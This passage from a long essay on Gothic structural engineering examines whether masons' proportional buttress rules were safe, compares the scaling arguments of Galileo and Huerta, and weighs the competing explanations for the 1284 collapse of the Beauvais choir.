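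Creep has a similar effect. Heyman knew about it, but his method does not account for time. Boothby and Coronelli also think he worried too little about cracks. He described the long cracks that run beside the nave walls in Gothic vaults as harmless, because the masonry on either side can carry its load separately. They reply that such cracks can grow and combine with creep or settlement. In their example, the apse of the church of San Bassiano, radial cracks already divide the vault, and they expect any eventual collapse to result from the combination of the cracks and the changed load paths.

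When a church has shifted, engineers can survey it again and draw a new line of thrust through its present shape, as Pieper did with the leaning piers at Lübeck. If a line still fits inside the masonry with a reasonable margin, the church is safe in that position. The drawing cannot show how far the piers will move in the next fifty years, so somebody has to measure whether they are still moving.

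More broadly, Boothby and Coronelli complain that many recent studies of bridges and moving supports consider, out of habit, only hinging in the plane of the arch. One group measured a much-rebuilt bridge with a laser scanner but then analysed it without sliding, settlement or the actual positions of vehicles. Several seismic studies considered only hinging along the length of the bridge, although a bridge is more likely to fail sideways in an earthquake. Boothby and Coronelli would keep Heyman's method for first estimates and for checking more detailed calculations.

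Their criticism is convincing about what these studies leave out, but they don't show how large the resulting errors are. When another reviewer asked for numerical examples, the critics pointed to existing figures for tensile strength and side walls, both of which make a structure stronger than Heyman's theory predicts. For sliding and creep, which can make it weaker, they answered that a full model would need a separate study.

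### Recent work on lines of thrust

*Thrust layouts in masonry gravity structures*, a 2025 paper by Nanayakkara, Liew and Gilbert, found a fault in how the line of thrust is drawn. The hanging-chain model divides an arch's weight into vertical strips. Real joints slope, so the model can apply part of one stone's weight to the line through another stone. Heyman had noticed this assumption in his own early work and called it unintentional.

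The chain can give a collapse load that is too high or too low. In one example, a block weighing 15 units stands on a wider block weighing 25 and is pushed sideways at the top. The chain gives a collapse load of 7 units, but the upper block tips at 4.5. The chain's figure is too high because it counts the lower block's weight as holding the upper block down, which would require the joint between them to resist being pulled apart. In another example, a flat arch of five stones on two columns, the chain gives a maximum central load of 9.9 kilonewtons. The true figure for blocks that cannot slide is 45.1, more than four times as much.

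Nanayakkara and colleagues replace the single line with a network of forces, which they call a thrust layout. Each stone's weight must enter the network within that stone. The network may carry tension inside a stone, but not across a joint. In both examples, the network gives the correct collapse load. A computer can now find such networks automatically.

For semicircular arches the correction is negligible (0.106 versus 0.1075), so most published analyses of simple arches probably still hold. Analyses of buttresses and flat arches are worth rechecking. The new method also allows tension inside the stones, the same relaxation that made Bagi's counterexamples possible, and the paper acknowledges that it does not resolve her objection about friction.

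Heyman expanded his 1966 paper into a book of the same name in 1995. The second edition adds sections on St Peter's in Rome, the dome of St Paul's in London and the vault of the Henry VII Chapel at Westminster. Cambridge University Press lists its publication dates as 11 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Bagi calls the book a fundamental reference for anyone working on historic masonry.

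## Were the rules right?

In 1638 Galileo argued that no rule of fixed proportions could be safe at every size. He wrote that every machine and structure has a limit "beyond which neither art nor nature can pass". If that holds for churches, the masons' fractions worked only because nobody had yet applied them to a church large enough to collapse.

### The square-cube law

Galileo began with a beam fixed into a wall at one end and carrying only its own weight. He worked out that its resistance to breaking is proportional to its cross-sectional area multiplied by its depth. He forgot that part of a bent beam must be in compression, but this proportion is correct.

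Suppose a carpenter makes a copy of the beam twice as large in every direction. The copy has 8 times the volume and weight, and the weight acts twice as far from the wall, so its turning effect is 16 times as great. The cross-section has 4 times the area and twice the depth, so the beam's resistance is only 8 times as great. Each doubling halves the ratio of resistance to turning effect, and a large enough copy breaks under its own weight.

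The same applies to bones. An animal three times as tall weighs 27 times as much, but its leg bones have only 9 times the cross-sectional area, so the stress in them is three times as high. Galileo concluded that a giant animal would need either stronger bones or disproportionately thick ones. He extended the argument, now known as the square-cube law, to ships, palaces and temples.

Many historians of engineering accepted it for masonry too. Huerta quotes William Parsons, who wrote in 1939 that Renaissance builders were trapped in a "vicious circle of ignorance" because they could neither test their materials nor calculate the loads on them. Robert Mark cited Galileo in 1990 to support his view that geometry alone can never make a structure safe. Huerta points out that this implies, oddly, that builders produced the great churches by following a wrong method.

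### Why a larger copy is no easier to overturn

Huerta replies that Galileo's law concerns strength, while the safety of masonry depends on stability. A buttress shows the difference. Let L stand for the size of a church, and suppose that a larger church copies a smaller one exactly, including the thickness of the vault. Every weight grows with L³. The thrust is a fixed fraction of the vault's weight, because the shape of the vault has not changed, so it grows with L³ too. The two turning effects about the outer foot of the buttress are then

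overturning moment = thrust × height, which grows with L³ × L = L⁴

resisting moment = weight × distance from the foot, which grows with L³ × L = L⁴.

The vault's thrust exerts a moment that tends to overturn the buttress, and the buttress's weight exerts a moment that resists it. The ratio of the two moments is the same at every size. In a church twice as large, both are 16 times as great, and the line of thrust meets the base at the same fraction of its depth. Galileo's beam fails when enlarged because it relies on the strength of its material, which doesn't keep up with the load. A buttress relies on its weight, which grows as fast as the load.

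The wind is less dangerous to a large church than to a small one. Wind pressure does not depend on the size of the building, so the wind's force grows with L² and its overturning moment with L³, while the building's resisting moment grows with L⁴. Wind is somewhat stronger higher up, but not nearly enough to reverse this.

Huerta accepts in *Galileo was Wrong* that Galileo's law itself is true. Stress is weight divided by area, so in geometrically similar buildings of size L it grows with L³/L² = L, and doubling a church's dimensions doubles the stress everywhere in it. Galileo's mistake was to assume that stress decides whether a vaulted building stands. His assumption does hold for Greek temples, where stone beams span the gaps between columns and break in bending if a builder enlarges them far enough.

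Huerta also compares three Renaissance domes. San Biagio at Montepulciano spans 14 metres, while St Peter's in Rome and the cathedral of Florence each span 42, yet all three have very similar proportions. A bone from an animal three times as large would be thicker relative to its length. Huerta chose the domes himself, so they prove little about domes in general, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that larger masonry structures need to be proportionally thicker.

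### How much strength is left

If stress grows with size, it must matter eventually, and how soon depends on how close existing buildings are to crushing their stone. The table compares Huerta's figures for the stress in the most heavily loaded parts of some very large buildings with the strength of a medium sandstone, which crushes at 20 newtons per square millimetre.

| Part of the building | Mean stress, N/mm² | Share of sandstone's strength |
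|---|---|---|
| Columns, church of Toussaint, Angers | 4.4 | 22% |
| Main pillars, Panthéon, Paris | 2.9 | 15% |
| Main pillars, Hagia Sophia | 2.2 | 11% |
| Main pillars, Palma de Mallorca | 2.2 | 11% |
| Main pillars, St Paul's, London | 1.9 | 10% |
| Main pillars, St Peter's, Rome | 1.7 | 9% |
| Main pillars, Beauvais | 1.3 | 7% |
| Base of the drum, Pantheon, Rome | 0.6 | 3% |

The builders did not all use this sandstone, so the table's last column is only for comparison. The slender columns at Angers would need a stone more than twice as strong to have the tenfold margin that Huerta finds in almost every case. At St Peter's, the piers carry a dome and drum weighing about 40,000 tonnes, and Huerta thinks a similar structure three times as big would have been possible. Its mean stress would be 5.1, a quarter of the sandstone's strength.

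A short calculation gives the span at which strength becomes the limit for an arch. If a semicircular arch has thickness t and a middle line of radius R, and its stone weighs γ per cubic metre, then half the arch weighs γ × t × πR/2 per metre of width. All of that weight passes through the joint at the springing.

Suppose the ring has a geometrical factor of safety of 2. In the thinnest ring that could stand, the line of thrust touches the outer face at the springing. In a ring twice as thick, the same line passes t/4 inside the face. The stone can carry the force evenly on a strip centred on that line, and the strip is t/2 deep. The stress is therefore

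σ = (γ × t × πR/2) ÷ (t/2) = πγR.

The thickness has cancelled out. Adding stone to the ring adds exactly as much load as it adds area, so a thicker ring of the same stone is not less stressed. Writing the span as 2R gives

greatest span = (2/π) × σ/γ.

Huerta allows a stress of 4 newtons per square millimetre, a fifth of the sandstone's strength, and takes the stone's weight as 20 kilonewtons (about 2 tonnes) per cubic metre. Dividing the stress by the weight (σ/γ) gives 200 metres, the height of a column of this stone that would produce the same stress at its foot. The greatest span is then about 127 metres, or 128 in Huerta's version. With no allowance for safety, it would be five times as long, about 640 metres. These spans are measured to the middle of the ring, so the clear span is about a tenth shorter.

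No Gothic vault came near this, not even the 23-metre nave at Girona, but some bridges came closer. A bridge built in the 1370s at Trezzo in northern Italy crossed the river Adda with a single arch of 72 metres. It was demolished for military reasons in 1416, and no stone arch exceeded its span until after 1900. The longest stone arch that Huerta lists, at Fong-Huan in China, dates from 1972 and spans 120 metres. Around 1500, Leonardo da Vinci designed a 240-metre bridge over the Golden Horn in Istanbul. Fritz Stüssi analysed the design in 1953 and found a maximum stress of 10 newtons per square millimetre, which a strong stone could carry.

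In a church, however, the piers reach the limit before the arches, because each pier carries a large area of vault and wall on a small cross-section. The main pillars at Beauvais would reach the same working stress of 4 if the cathedral were three times as large, with a vault nearly 150 metres high. The columns at Angers already exceed it. The ground may give way much sooner than the stone, since pressure on the soil also doubles when the church doubles in size, and soft clay yields at a tiny fraction of the stress that crushes sandstone. A master could make the foundations wider than the rule of proportion required, but he had to know that the larger church needed it.

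### Checking a buttress

The argument from scale shows that a safe set of proportions stays safe in a larger copy, but not that three tenths or a quarter of the span was safe to begin with. Showing that requires calculating the thrust of a vault and tracing it to the ground.

Take a choir 10 metres wide, divided into bays 5 metres long. The capitals are 10 metres above the floor and the transverse arches are semicircular, so the crown is at 15 metres, the height Lechler called right. The webs are 20 centimetres thick. Allowing for their curvature, the ribs and some filling, the vault might weigh 0.8 tonnes for each square metre of floor. Half a bay covers 25 square metres and weighs 20 tonnes. If the weight is spread evenly, its centre of gravity is 2.5 metres from the springing, and the thrust is

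20 × 2.5 / 5 = 10 tonnes.

A buttress between two bays takes half of this from each, so it receives 10 tonnes of sideways push at a height of 10 metres and 20 tonnes of vault weight on its inner face. In this example, the buttress is 1 metre broad, and its depth includes the thickness of the wall. It keeps its full depth up to the springing and stops there. Real buttresses usually taper but also rise higher, and the two differences partly cancel.

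The German choir rule gives a depth of 3 metres, and the buttress weighs 60 tonnes. Taking moments about the outer foot, the force meets the base at a distance of

(60 × 1.5 + 20 × 3 − 10 × 10) / 80 = 0.63 metres

inside it. The buttress stands. It has the same weight and depth as the one that illustrated the safe theorem, which toppled at 10 tonnes, and it survives here because the weight of the vault now helps to hold it down.

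Derand's construction gives a 2.5-metre buttress for a semicircular arch. The same calculation puts the force only 0.18 metres inside the foot, so this buttress also stands, but barely.

Both figures leave out the wall between the buttresses. If the wall is 1 metre thick and half of it is windows, it adds 40 tonnes per bay. Where the masons bonded it properly to the buttress, the two would have to tip together.

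| | German rule, 3s/10 | Derand, s/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the buttress | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Force meets the base, buttress alone | 0.63 m inside the foot | 0.18 m inside the foot |
| Force meets the base, with the wall | 1.25 m inside the foot | 0.84 m inside the foot |
| Edge of the middle third | 1.00 m | 0.83 m |

With the wall included, both buttresses pass even Rankine's strict middle-third test, though Derand's passes by only a centimetre. A mason who used Derand's depth at the springing and widened the buttress towards the ground, as many did, would have had a larger margin.

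So both rules give a safe buttress here, but the result depends on quantities that neither rule includes. If the bays measured 10 metres by 10, each buttress would receive twice the thrust. Without the wall, the force would then pass only 10 centimetres inside the foot of the German buttress, and Derand's would fall. The rules also assume a light vault. According to Huerta, Gothic rules generally make the buttress about a quarter of the span, while Renaissance rules make it between a third and a half, because Renaissance vaults were much heavier.

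The village church of Guimarei in Spain may show what happens when a builder ignores this. Its nave has a heavy barrel vault, which has pushed the walls far out of plumb, and a later builder added stepped buttresses to hold them. The nave's original buttresses have the same dimensions as those of the Gothic presbytery next to it. Perhaps the builder copied buttresses that worked for a rib vault and used them for a barrel vault that pushed much harder.

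### Buttresses that crack and lean

The calculation above treats the buttress as a solid block. Engineers had made the same assumption since La Hire in 1712, and Ochsendorf shows that it overestimates how much thrust a buttress can resist. Because its joints cannot resist tension, a real buttress cracks as it begins to tip, along a line that runs upwards from the outer foot to the inner face. The masonry below the crack stays on the ground, so its weight no longer holds the buttress down. The French engineer Louis Vicat saw this in 1832, when he tested masonry piers for suspension bridges by pulling them over with a cable. Jules Dupuit explained how to locate the crack in his treatise on masonry arches, published in 1870 after his death. It begins where the line of thrust leaves the middle third of the buttress's thickness.

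Dupuit's condition, with a straight crack, noticeably lowers the thrust that each buttress can resist. The German buttress would overturn at 15 tonnes as a solid block, but at 11.7 tonnes with the crack, leaving about 16 tonnes of its own masonry on the ground. Derand's buttress would resist 11.3 tonnes as a solid block but only 9.1 once it cracks. Since the vault pushes with 10 tonnes, Derand's buttress would pass the solid-block calculation but fall if it had to stand alone, so it needs either the support of the wall or a broader foot.

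Leaning reduces the margin further. Ochsendorf notes that the distortions of large churches often exceed 300 millimetres. If the German buttress leans outward by that much at the springing, its weight and the vault's weight both move closer to the outer foot. Treated as a solid block, it would then overturn at 13.5 tonnes instead of 15. The vault also spreads and sinks, which raises its thrust. The lean may keep growing, because a leaning buttress presses harder on the outer edge of its foundation, which then sinks further.

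*The safety of masonry buttresses* (2010) adds that a buttress may separate from the wall altogether, and then the helpful figures in the table no longer apply. An engineer examining an old church therefore has to check whether the two are still bonded.

Ochsendorf found that the arch usually falls while the buttresses stay up. A buttress deep enough to stay standing may therefore not be deep enough to save the vault, since a small lean may widen the span until the arch folds. The rules set only the buttress's depth, and how far it leans depends on the ground and the builder's care. Their margin has to cover an unknown amount of later leaning, which is a good reason to prefer the German depth to one that only just passes the calculation.

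### A test of Derand and Gil

Angelillo, Fortunato and colleagues (2013) made a more general check in *Singular stress fields in masonry structures: Derand was right*. They treat masonry as a material that cannot resist tension, apply the theory to typical walls, arches and portals, and report that the rules of both Derand and Gil are valid.

In *Limit Analysis for Unilateral Masonry-like Structures*, Fortunato, Babilio and colleagues use simple examples to explain a method that extends the line of thrust to the whole body of the masonry. The engineer looks for a pattern of compression that balances the loads at every point of a wall. Part of the force may run along a thin line inside the wall, as if through a hidden bar or arch. If such a pattern exists, the load is either safe or exactly at its limit. To prove that it is safe, the engineer must find a pattern that compresses every point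 of the wall in all directions.

One example is a rectangular wall that carries an even load on top and stands on a fixed base. Fortunato and colleagues prove that a square wall of this kind is safe, but the margin they can guarantee shrinks as the wall gets taller relative to its width. Scaling a church up or down doesn't change the ratio of height to width, so the result agrees with Huerta's argument. It also supports Valadier's complaint that Derand ignored the height of the buttress.

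One test could confirm both Derand's and Gil's rules, even though they disagree so much for wide churches, because the safe theorem sets a minimum depth and anything above it passes. At 10 metres, one rule gives 2.5 metres and the other 2.2, and both can be safe. A third rule that gave 4 metres would pass as well. The tests also treat the structure as a flat section, so they don't cover long bays or a wall that has come loose. *Geometrical proportioning of masonry arch bridges* (Monaco, 2025) similarly checks bridge formulas from the Renaissance to the early twentieth century against modern calculations.

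### Why Gil could make large buttresses slimmer

The argument from scale assumed that a wider church has a thicker vault, but Gothic webs were often no thicker in wider churches. Masons built them about 20 centimetres thick over spans of both 10 and 15 metres, because the thickness depended more on the blocks they could conveniently lay than on the size of the bay.

Suppose the choir in the example is twice as large in every direction, except that its webs, ribs and filling still weigh 0.8 tonnes per square metre. The thrust on each buttress is then 40 tonnes, compared with 80 for an exact copy. The German rule gives a buttress 6 metres deep, and the force meets its base at a third of the depth from the outer foot, compared with about a fifth in the smaller church. A depth of 4.7 metres would give the larger buttress the same relative margin as the smaller one. The 6-metre buttress is safe,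 but more than a fifth of its stone is unnecessary.

Gil's formula makes this kind of saving. *Geometry and equilibrium*, another of Huerta's papers, describes proportional rules as essentially correct for most cases, and Gil's as a finer adjustment for thin late Gothic vaults and tower walls. The same reasoning applies to towers. Wind is the main sideways load, and the overturning moment it causes grows only with L³, so a larger tower can have proportionally thinner walls.

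However, Gil seems to have gone slightly too far for vaults. If a vault's thickness is constant, its thrust grows with s² and the overturning moment with s³. The buttress's resistance is its weight times half its depth. Gil made each buttress half as broad as it is deep, and its height grows with the span, so this resistance grows with depth³ × s. To keep the margin constant, the depth must grow with s^(2/3).

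For a plain vault over a square bay, Gil's depth grows with the square root of the span s, which is too slow. Between spans of 36 and 81 feet, the depth should increase by a factor of 1.72, but Gil increases it by 1.5, so the resistance falls by a third relative to the thrust. His rule would do little harm over the spans of ordinary Spanish churches, but if a builder kept applying it to wider naves, one would eventually collapse. This is another reason to think that he meant it for a limited range.

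### What it means for a rule to be right

The forces in a standing church are already in balance, whether or not anyone has analysed them. An engineer who draws a line of thrust inside its buttresses and declares it safe has therefore learned nothing new about whether it can stand under its own weight.

Engineers accept this kind of evidence. *More on masonry arches* (Camilleri, 2023) cites 1996 guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, which says that if a structure has already carried a high proportion of its design load without distress, engineers should assume it is serviceable even if it does not comply with the code. A cathedral meets that condition unusually well, because most of its load is its own weight, which it has carried since the builders removed the centering. Its age is much weaker evidence about an earthquake of a kind it has not been through, or about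 a pier that is still moving.

A standing church does not show how much margin it has or whether the next one will stand. With theory, an engineer can find the margin by calculating how far the line of thrust can move before a hinge forms. Heyman says that plastic theory turns requirements about stress into requirements about geometry, so the margin is a distance the engineer can measure on a drawing. A hundred sound vaults of 10 metres do not prove that one of 20 metres will stand, and Galileo's argument gave a respectable reason to doubt it. The scaling argument justifies the step from the smaller vaults to the larger one, provided that the larger church is a scaled copy.

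The theory can also be used to reject a rule, such as San Nicolás's claim that filling behind a cross vault could replace its buttresses. In the choir above, a windowless wall a tenth of the span thick would overturn under a thrust of 7 tonnes, and the vault pushes with 10 tonnes. Filling cannot remove this thrust, so a builder who followed his advice would have needed much thicker walls.

Huerta goes further and claims that medieval masters understood masonry architecture more deeply than modern engineers and architects do. The calculations do not support a claim that strong, because they show only that certain fractions were sufficient for certain vaults. Any fraction above the minimum would have passed, including one that a master chose because it was easy to draw or because his own master had used it. The rules were independent of size, as stability is. This may reflect insight into equilibrium,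 but it may equally reflect the convenience of designing with compasses.

The limits of the rules follow from the same calculations. A proportional rule carries over to a larger church if the vault, bays and height all keep the same proportions, the ground is firm, and the piers are far from crushing. A master who raised the vault without enlarging the rest in proportion was no longer copying a proven design, and he had no rule for working out how much of the safety margin he had used. The calculations above leave out flying buttresses, which a tall choir with aisles needs.

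## Why did the choir of Beauvais fall in 1284?

Beauvais had the highest vaults of any Gothic church, and some of them fell twelve years after the clergy moved into the choir. No surviving document gives the cause. Since the nineteenth century, engineers and historians have blamed broken shafts, sinking foundations, wind, late changes to the design and piers that slowly bent. If the choir fell because of its size, Galileo was at least partly right about masonry, but if it fell because the builders departed from the proportions of earlier churches, the collapse is not evidence against proportional rules.

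### The building and its collapse

After a fire damaged the old cathedral in 1225, Bishop Milon de Nanteuil decided to replace its choir in the new French style. *Cathédrale de Beauvais* (Vernhes, Renault and Zotna, 2024), a two-part study of the church and the ground beneath it, describes what followed. By the 1250s the masons had finished the two lower storeys, the main arcade and the triforium. Bishop Guillaume de Grès then apparently decided to make the high windows about 5 metres taller than planned, which raised the vaults by the same amount. The clergy began using the choir in 1272. On 29 November 1284, vaults fell in the straight part of the choir, between the crossing and the rounded east end.

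Other accounts give different dates. *Gothic Cathedrals* (Como, 2013) dates the start of work on the choir to 1247, and the history published by Beauvais Cathedral dates its completion to about 1260. Several explanations rely on the vaults having stood for twelve years before they fell, but if they were already up in 1260, they stood for about twenty-four years.

According to the cathedral's history, the flying buttresses twisted and broke, but the rounded end, where the piers stand closer together, suffered little. The timber roof stayed up and bridged the gap. Repairs lasted until about 1340, longer than the original construction. The masons set a new pier between each pair of old ones, turning three long bays into six short ones. They also replaced the four-part vaults with six-part vaults, which have an extra arch across the middle.

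### Beauvais compared with Amiens

Amiens Cathedral, begun in 1220, has vaults about 42 metres high. The table uses Como's dimensions for both churches. Its middle column shows an exact copy of Amiens, enlarged to the height of Beauvais.

| | Amiens | Amiens enlarged | Beauvais before 1284 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the vault | 42 m | 48 m | 48 m |
| Width between pier centres | 15 m | 17 m | 15 m |
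| Length of a bay | 7.5 m | 8.6 m | 9 m |
| Diameter of pier, lower part | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | 1.6 m |
| Diameter of pier, upper part | 1.5 m | 1.7 m | 1.25 m |
| Height of pier up to the roof, in lower diameters | 24 | 24 | 30 |

Beauvais departed from the proportions of Amiens. Its vaults were a seventh higher and its bays a fifth longer. Each pier carried about a fifth more vault, yet its cross-section was about a fifth smaller. Como calculates that the vault pushed on each lower flying buttress with a force of 19 tonnes, compared with 16.5 at Amiens, and this push acted higher above the ground. The upper part of each Beauvais pier also stood off-centre on the lower part.

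These dimensions come from simplified models, and sources disagree on them. Murray, in *Saint-Pierre de Beauvais*, calls the central space unusually broad, while Como gives it about the same width as the one at Amiens. Errors of that size would not eliminate the difference in the piers.

### What greater size changes

A church scaled up in exact proportion is as stable under its own weight as the original, and safer against wind of the same pressure.

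Slender piers behave differently. A pier buckles when it bends sideways under load and the bend carries the load further off its axis, which bends it more. For a round column of height h and diameter d, free to turn at both ends, the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler's formula gives the stress at which this happens as

σ = π²E/16 × (d/h)²,

where E is the stiffness of the material. An exact copy has the same ratio d/h, so it buckles at the same stress. But the stress from its weight grows with the building's size L, so the larger pier is closer to buckling.

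| Danger | How the safety margin changes with size | Copy of Amiens at 48 m |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning under its own weight | stays the same | no change |
| Overturning by a given wind pressure | grows with L | one seventh larger |
| Buckling of a pier | shrinks with 1/L | one eighth smaller |
| Crushing of the stone | shrinks with 1/L | one eighth smaller |
| Failure of clay under the foundations | shrinks with 1/L | one eighth smaller |

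Gravel is more forgiving than clay, because it can bear more pressure under a wider and deeper foundation.

The advantage against wind is smaller in a real storm because wind is faster higher up. Como assumes that wind speed in a town grows as the 0.35 to 0.40 power of height. Pressure depends on the square of the speed, so it grows as the 0.7 to 0.8 power of height, and the gain falls from one seventh to 3 or 4 per cent.

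Como also calculated the wind that would bring down a cross-section of Amiens. In the weakest mechanism he examined, both sides of the church lean over together. The cross-section collapses this way when the pressure near the top of the roof reaches 167 kilograms per square metre, which he converts to a wind of 146 km/h, measured 10 metres above the ground. That conversion appears to contain an error, because the pressure formula earlier in the same chapter gives a wind of only about 100 km/h, which is still a severe storm. A mechanism he did not examine might need even less wind.

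Size alone made little difference between 42 and 48 metres. A copy of Amiens enlarged to 48 metres would have lost an eighth of its margin against buckling. Making a pier 30 diameters tall instead of 24 lowers the stress at which it buckles by more than a third, even before counting the heavier load on it. Euler's formula is only a rough guide to masonry, which cracks as it bends, but it shows that the piers' greater slenderness mattered much more than the building's greater size.

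### Viollet-le-Duc's broken shafts

Viollet-le-Duc, writing in the 1850s and 1860s, attributed the collapse to how the masons had built the upper piers. Beside each pier stood slender shafts, each cut from a single stone, which helped to support the block where the vault ribs met the lower flying buttress. The pier consisted of many courses with mortar between them. In his account, the pier shortened as the mortar slowly compressed under load. The shafts had no mortar joints, so they took on more and more of the weight until they broke. The block above them then tilted, the flying buttress deformed, and the vault fell.

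This process is physically sound and would explain a delay of years. But Maury Wolfe and Robert Mark objected in 1976 that the repairs were much too extensive for such a local fault. Peterman's student engineering report, *Analysis and Design of Various Medieval Vaulting Technologies*, summarises their argument that if only the shafts had been too weak, the masons could have replaced them and left the rest alone.

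The objection assumes that the masons knew what had gone wrong. Doubling the number of supports roughly halves the weight, thrust and wind load on each one, so it is a sensible repair for almost any suspected cause. The masons may have chosen it because they didn't know why the choir had fallen.

Another difficulty is that Como finds the combined load at the top of the pier lay towards the inside of the church, which would have relieved the outer shafts. Settlement could still have loaded them later, but nobody has shown by how much. If Viollet-le-Duc was right, the main cause was the mixture of jointed piers and solid shafts, which could cause trouble in a smaller church too.

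### Benouville and Heyman: a stable design

The architect Léon Benouville published a reconstruction of the original choir in 1891. According to *Beauvais Cathedral*, a review of the competing explanations (Rodríguez Elizalde, 2025), Benouville considered the first design sound and blamed poor work in the last stages of construction and badly conceived changes to the plan. By his account, altered proportions were part of the cause, although careless work could make a church collapse whatever its proportions.

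Heyman reached a similar conclusion in 1967 by applying plastic theory. He found that the choir as a whole could stand, and pointed out that it had stood for twelve years. He thought the fall probably began with something local and trivial.

The safe theorem implies that a choir that matched Heyman's analysis and did not change would still be standing. The choir at Beauvais fell, so either it differed from his drawing, or it changed after 1272, or it failed in a way that the theory leaves out. All three are possible. Stoddard, in *The Cathedral of Beauvais*, notes that the rebuilding makes the original design hard to reconstruct. The theory also treats the stones as rigid, so it does not account for a pier that bends a little more each year.

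Quintas (1995), in *A Study Of Structural Behaviour Of Beauvais Cathedral*, questioned Heyman's conclusion. He assumed that the transverse arches supported the vault along with the ribs, and found that the arches could not carry their share of the load. He suggested that part of the structure had become unstable before the whole reached its limit. But his result rules out only one way of carrying the load. If there was another, the load could have shifted to it, unless the arches failed too suddenly.

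### The ground under the piers

Heyman needed a cause that took about twelve years to act, and he later suggested that the soil under the piers had slowly consolidated. A load consolidates wet ground by squeezing water out of it, which can take many years in clay. If some piers sank more than others, the vaults between them would distort. The art historian Paul Frankl had also blamed the foundations in 1962.

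Wolfe and Mark replied that the existing building shows no sign of major uneven settlement. Vernhes and colleagues examined the ground more closely in the second part of their study. Five borings made in 2001 and 2021 reached the bottom of the transept foundations, about 6 to 8 metres below the present street. The foundations are probably at least 5 metres wide at the base, although Como describes Gothic foundations as generally too small. They rest on a bed of old river sand and flint gravel about 4 metres thick, with weathered chalk below it.

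Water passes through both the gravel and the weathered chalk at roughly a tenth of a millimetre per second, which is much too fast for slow consolidation. The ground probably sank by several centimetres during construction, and the masons could correct for this as they built. Little movement would have remained after 1272. The repairs are consistent with this, since the masons evidently trusted the old foundations enough to add the weight of the new work without strengthening them.

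All five borings are in the transept. Vernhes and colleagues think the choir very likely rests on similar foundations, but nobody has drilled there to check. A foundation failure would still have to explain why only the upper parts of the straight bays fell, and it is the least likely of the main explanations. If the foundations did fail, the choir's size would have contributed by raising the pressure on the soil, but so would its long bays, which put more weight on each pier.

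### Wind and the intermediate piers

The choir has two aisles on each side, so each flying buttress crosses them in two spans, with a slim intermediate pier between the spans. Wolfe and Mark built a photoelastic model of the cross-section and loaded it to represent wind. They concluded that winds from alternating directions had cracked the intermediate piers, and that this damage eventually brought down the vaults.

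Repeated storms would explain why the choir stood for several years before it fell, and a slim pier high above the aisle roofs is a plausible weak point. But a solid plastic model can show only where a joint might open, not how the forces would shift afterwards. Como adds that no historical account mentions a storm before the fall. In the cathedral's own history, a storm is the likely trigger, but the only evidence given is the building's height and exposed position.

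Another theory about wind, from a 1987 engineering report, is that gusts made one flying buttress and its outer support sway, with each gust adding to the movement. The gusts would have to arrive at close to the structure's own rate of swaying. Como, by contrast, treats cathedrals as rigid enough for wind to act as a steady push.

Neither theory gives strong reason to blame the choir's size. In a larger copy with the same proportions, a given wind pressure produces the same bending stress in a pier as in the original, but the pier's greater weight presses its joints together more firmly, so it is less likely to crack. If Wolfe and Mark were right, the choir fell because its intermediate piers were too slender for their position.

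### Long bays and raised vaults

In 1885 Louis Pihan blamed the distance between the piers, noting that the straight bays gave no further trouble after the masons halved that distance. Robert Branner returned to this explanation in 1962 and added the extreme thinness of the piers. The survival of the choir's rounded end supports both accounts, since its bays were already narrow. But its curved plan also made it stiffer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bay width.

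In his 1989 book on the cathedral, Stephen Murray links the fall to changes in the design during construction. In Rodríguez Elizalde's summary, shortages of money led to inconsistent work, and one bay of the choir was especially wide and poorly buttressed. Its failure could have pulled down the bays next to it. Rodríguez Elizalde gives the span there as more than 15 metres, which must be the width across the choir, because the bays were only about 9 metres long.

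Vernhes and colleagues favour a related explanation in which the builders raised the vaults after fixing the dimensions of everything below. The taller upper storey was too flexible to resist the ribs' push for long. Small movements accumulated until the stones of the ribs no longer pressed firmly against one another, and the vaults fell.

A simple calculation suggests how much the decision could have mattered. In Como's reconstruction, the upper part of each pier is 18 metres long. If all 5 extra metres went into this part, it would otherwise have been 13 metres long. With the same thickness and the same supports at its ends, it would then have had a buckling stress of

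(13/18)² = 0.52

times the earlier value. The builders would have cut the pier's resistance to buckling almost in half while raising the church by little more than a tenth.

Both accounts attribute the collapse to changed proportions. They rest on careful study of the building and fit the location of the damage, but neither includes a calculation showing that the original height would have been safe and the new one was not. Vernhes and colleagues also infer the cause partly from the repairs, but those repairs would have helped against most of the other suspected causes too. It is also uncertain whether Bishop Guillaume changed the height, since Vernhes and colleagues write only that he "apparently" did so.

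Jean-Louis Taupin, an architect who worked on the cathedral in the 1990s, thought the collapse was more limited than others did and stressed how much the building depended on iron ties. Its recent history partly supports him. Workmen removed ties in the 1960s because they seemed ugly and unnecessary. About twenty years later, cracks appeared in the transept, and engineers had to prop it with timber and put the ironwork back. The transept dates from the sixteenth century, so the cracks show how little movement the building can withstand, but not what happened in 1284.

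### Como's slowly buckling piers

Como (2009), in *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284*, proposed that the main piers themselves had buckled, and his later book chapter gives the calculation. He began with the loads at the top of the pier. The roof and upper walls press straight down its axis with 83.6 tonnes. A statue, a pinnacle and a block of masonry add 9 tonnes, 0.80 metres towards the outside. The vault, less the upward push of the flying buttress, adds 50 tonnes at the inner face, 0.625 metres from the axis. The combined load of 142.6 tonnes therefore acts

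(50 × 0.625 − 9 × 0.80) / 142.6 = 0.17 metres

inside the axis. A round joint stays fully closed only if the force is within an eighth of the diameter from its centre, here 0.16 metres. The top joint was thus already on the point of opening at the outer face, although the average stress was only about 1.1 newtons per square millimetre, far below what would crush the stone.

Further down, the pier changes thickness and its axis shifts, which bends it towards the middle of the choir. The aisle vault resists this only weakly and moves with the pier. Como took the new masonry's stiffness as 5,000 to 10,000 newtons per square millimetre, and in a computer model the pier could then carry much more than its actual load. But lime mortar creeps, and Como estimates that this could reduce the effective stiffness to a quarter of its initial value. At that stiffness, the pier keeps bending until it fails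 under its ordinary load.

This is the most detailed explanation, and it doesn't require a storm or earthquake. But much of it depends on the stiffness, which Como assumed from typical values and did not measure at Beauvais. The model may also contain an error. Como gives the load's distance from the inner face as 0.46 metres, but later calls the same figure its eccentricity, which normally means the distance from the centre. If the model placed the load 0.46 metres off-centre instead of 0.17, it greatly exaggerated the bending.

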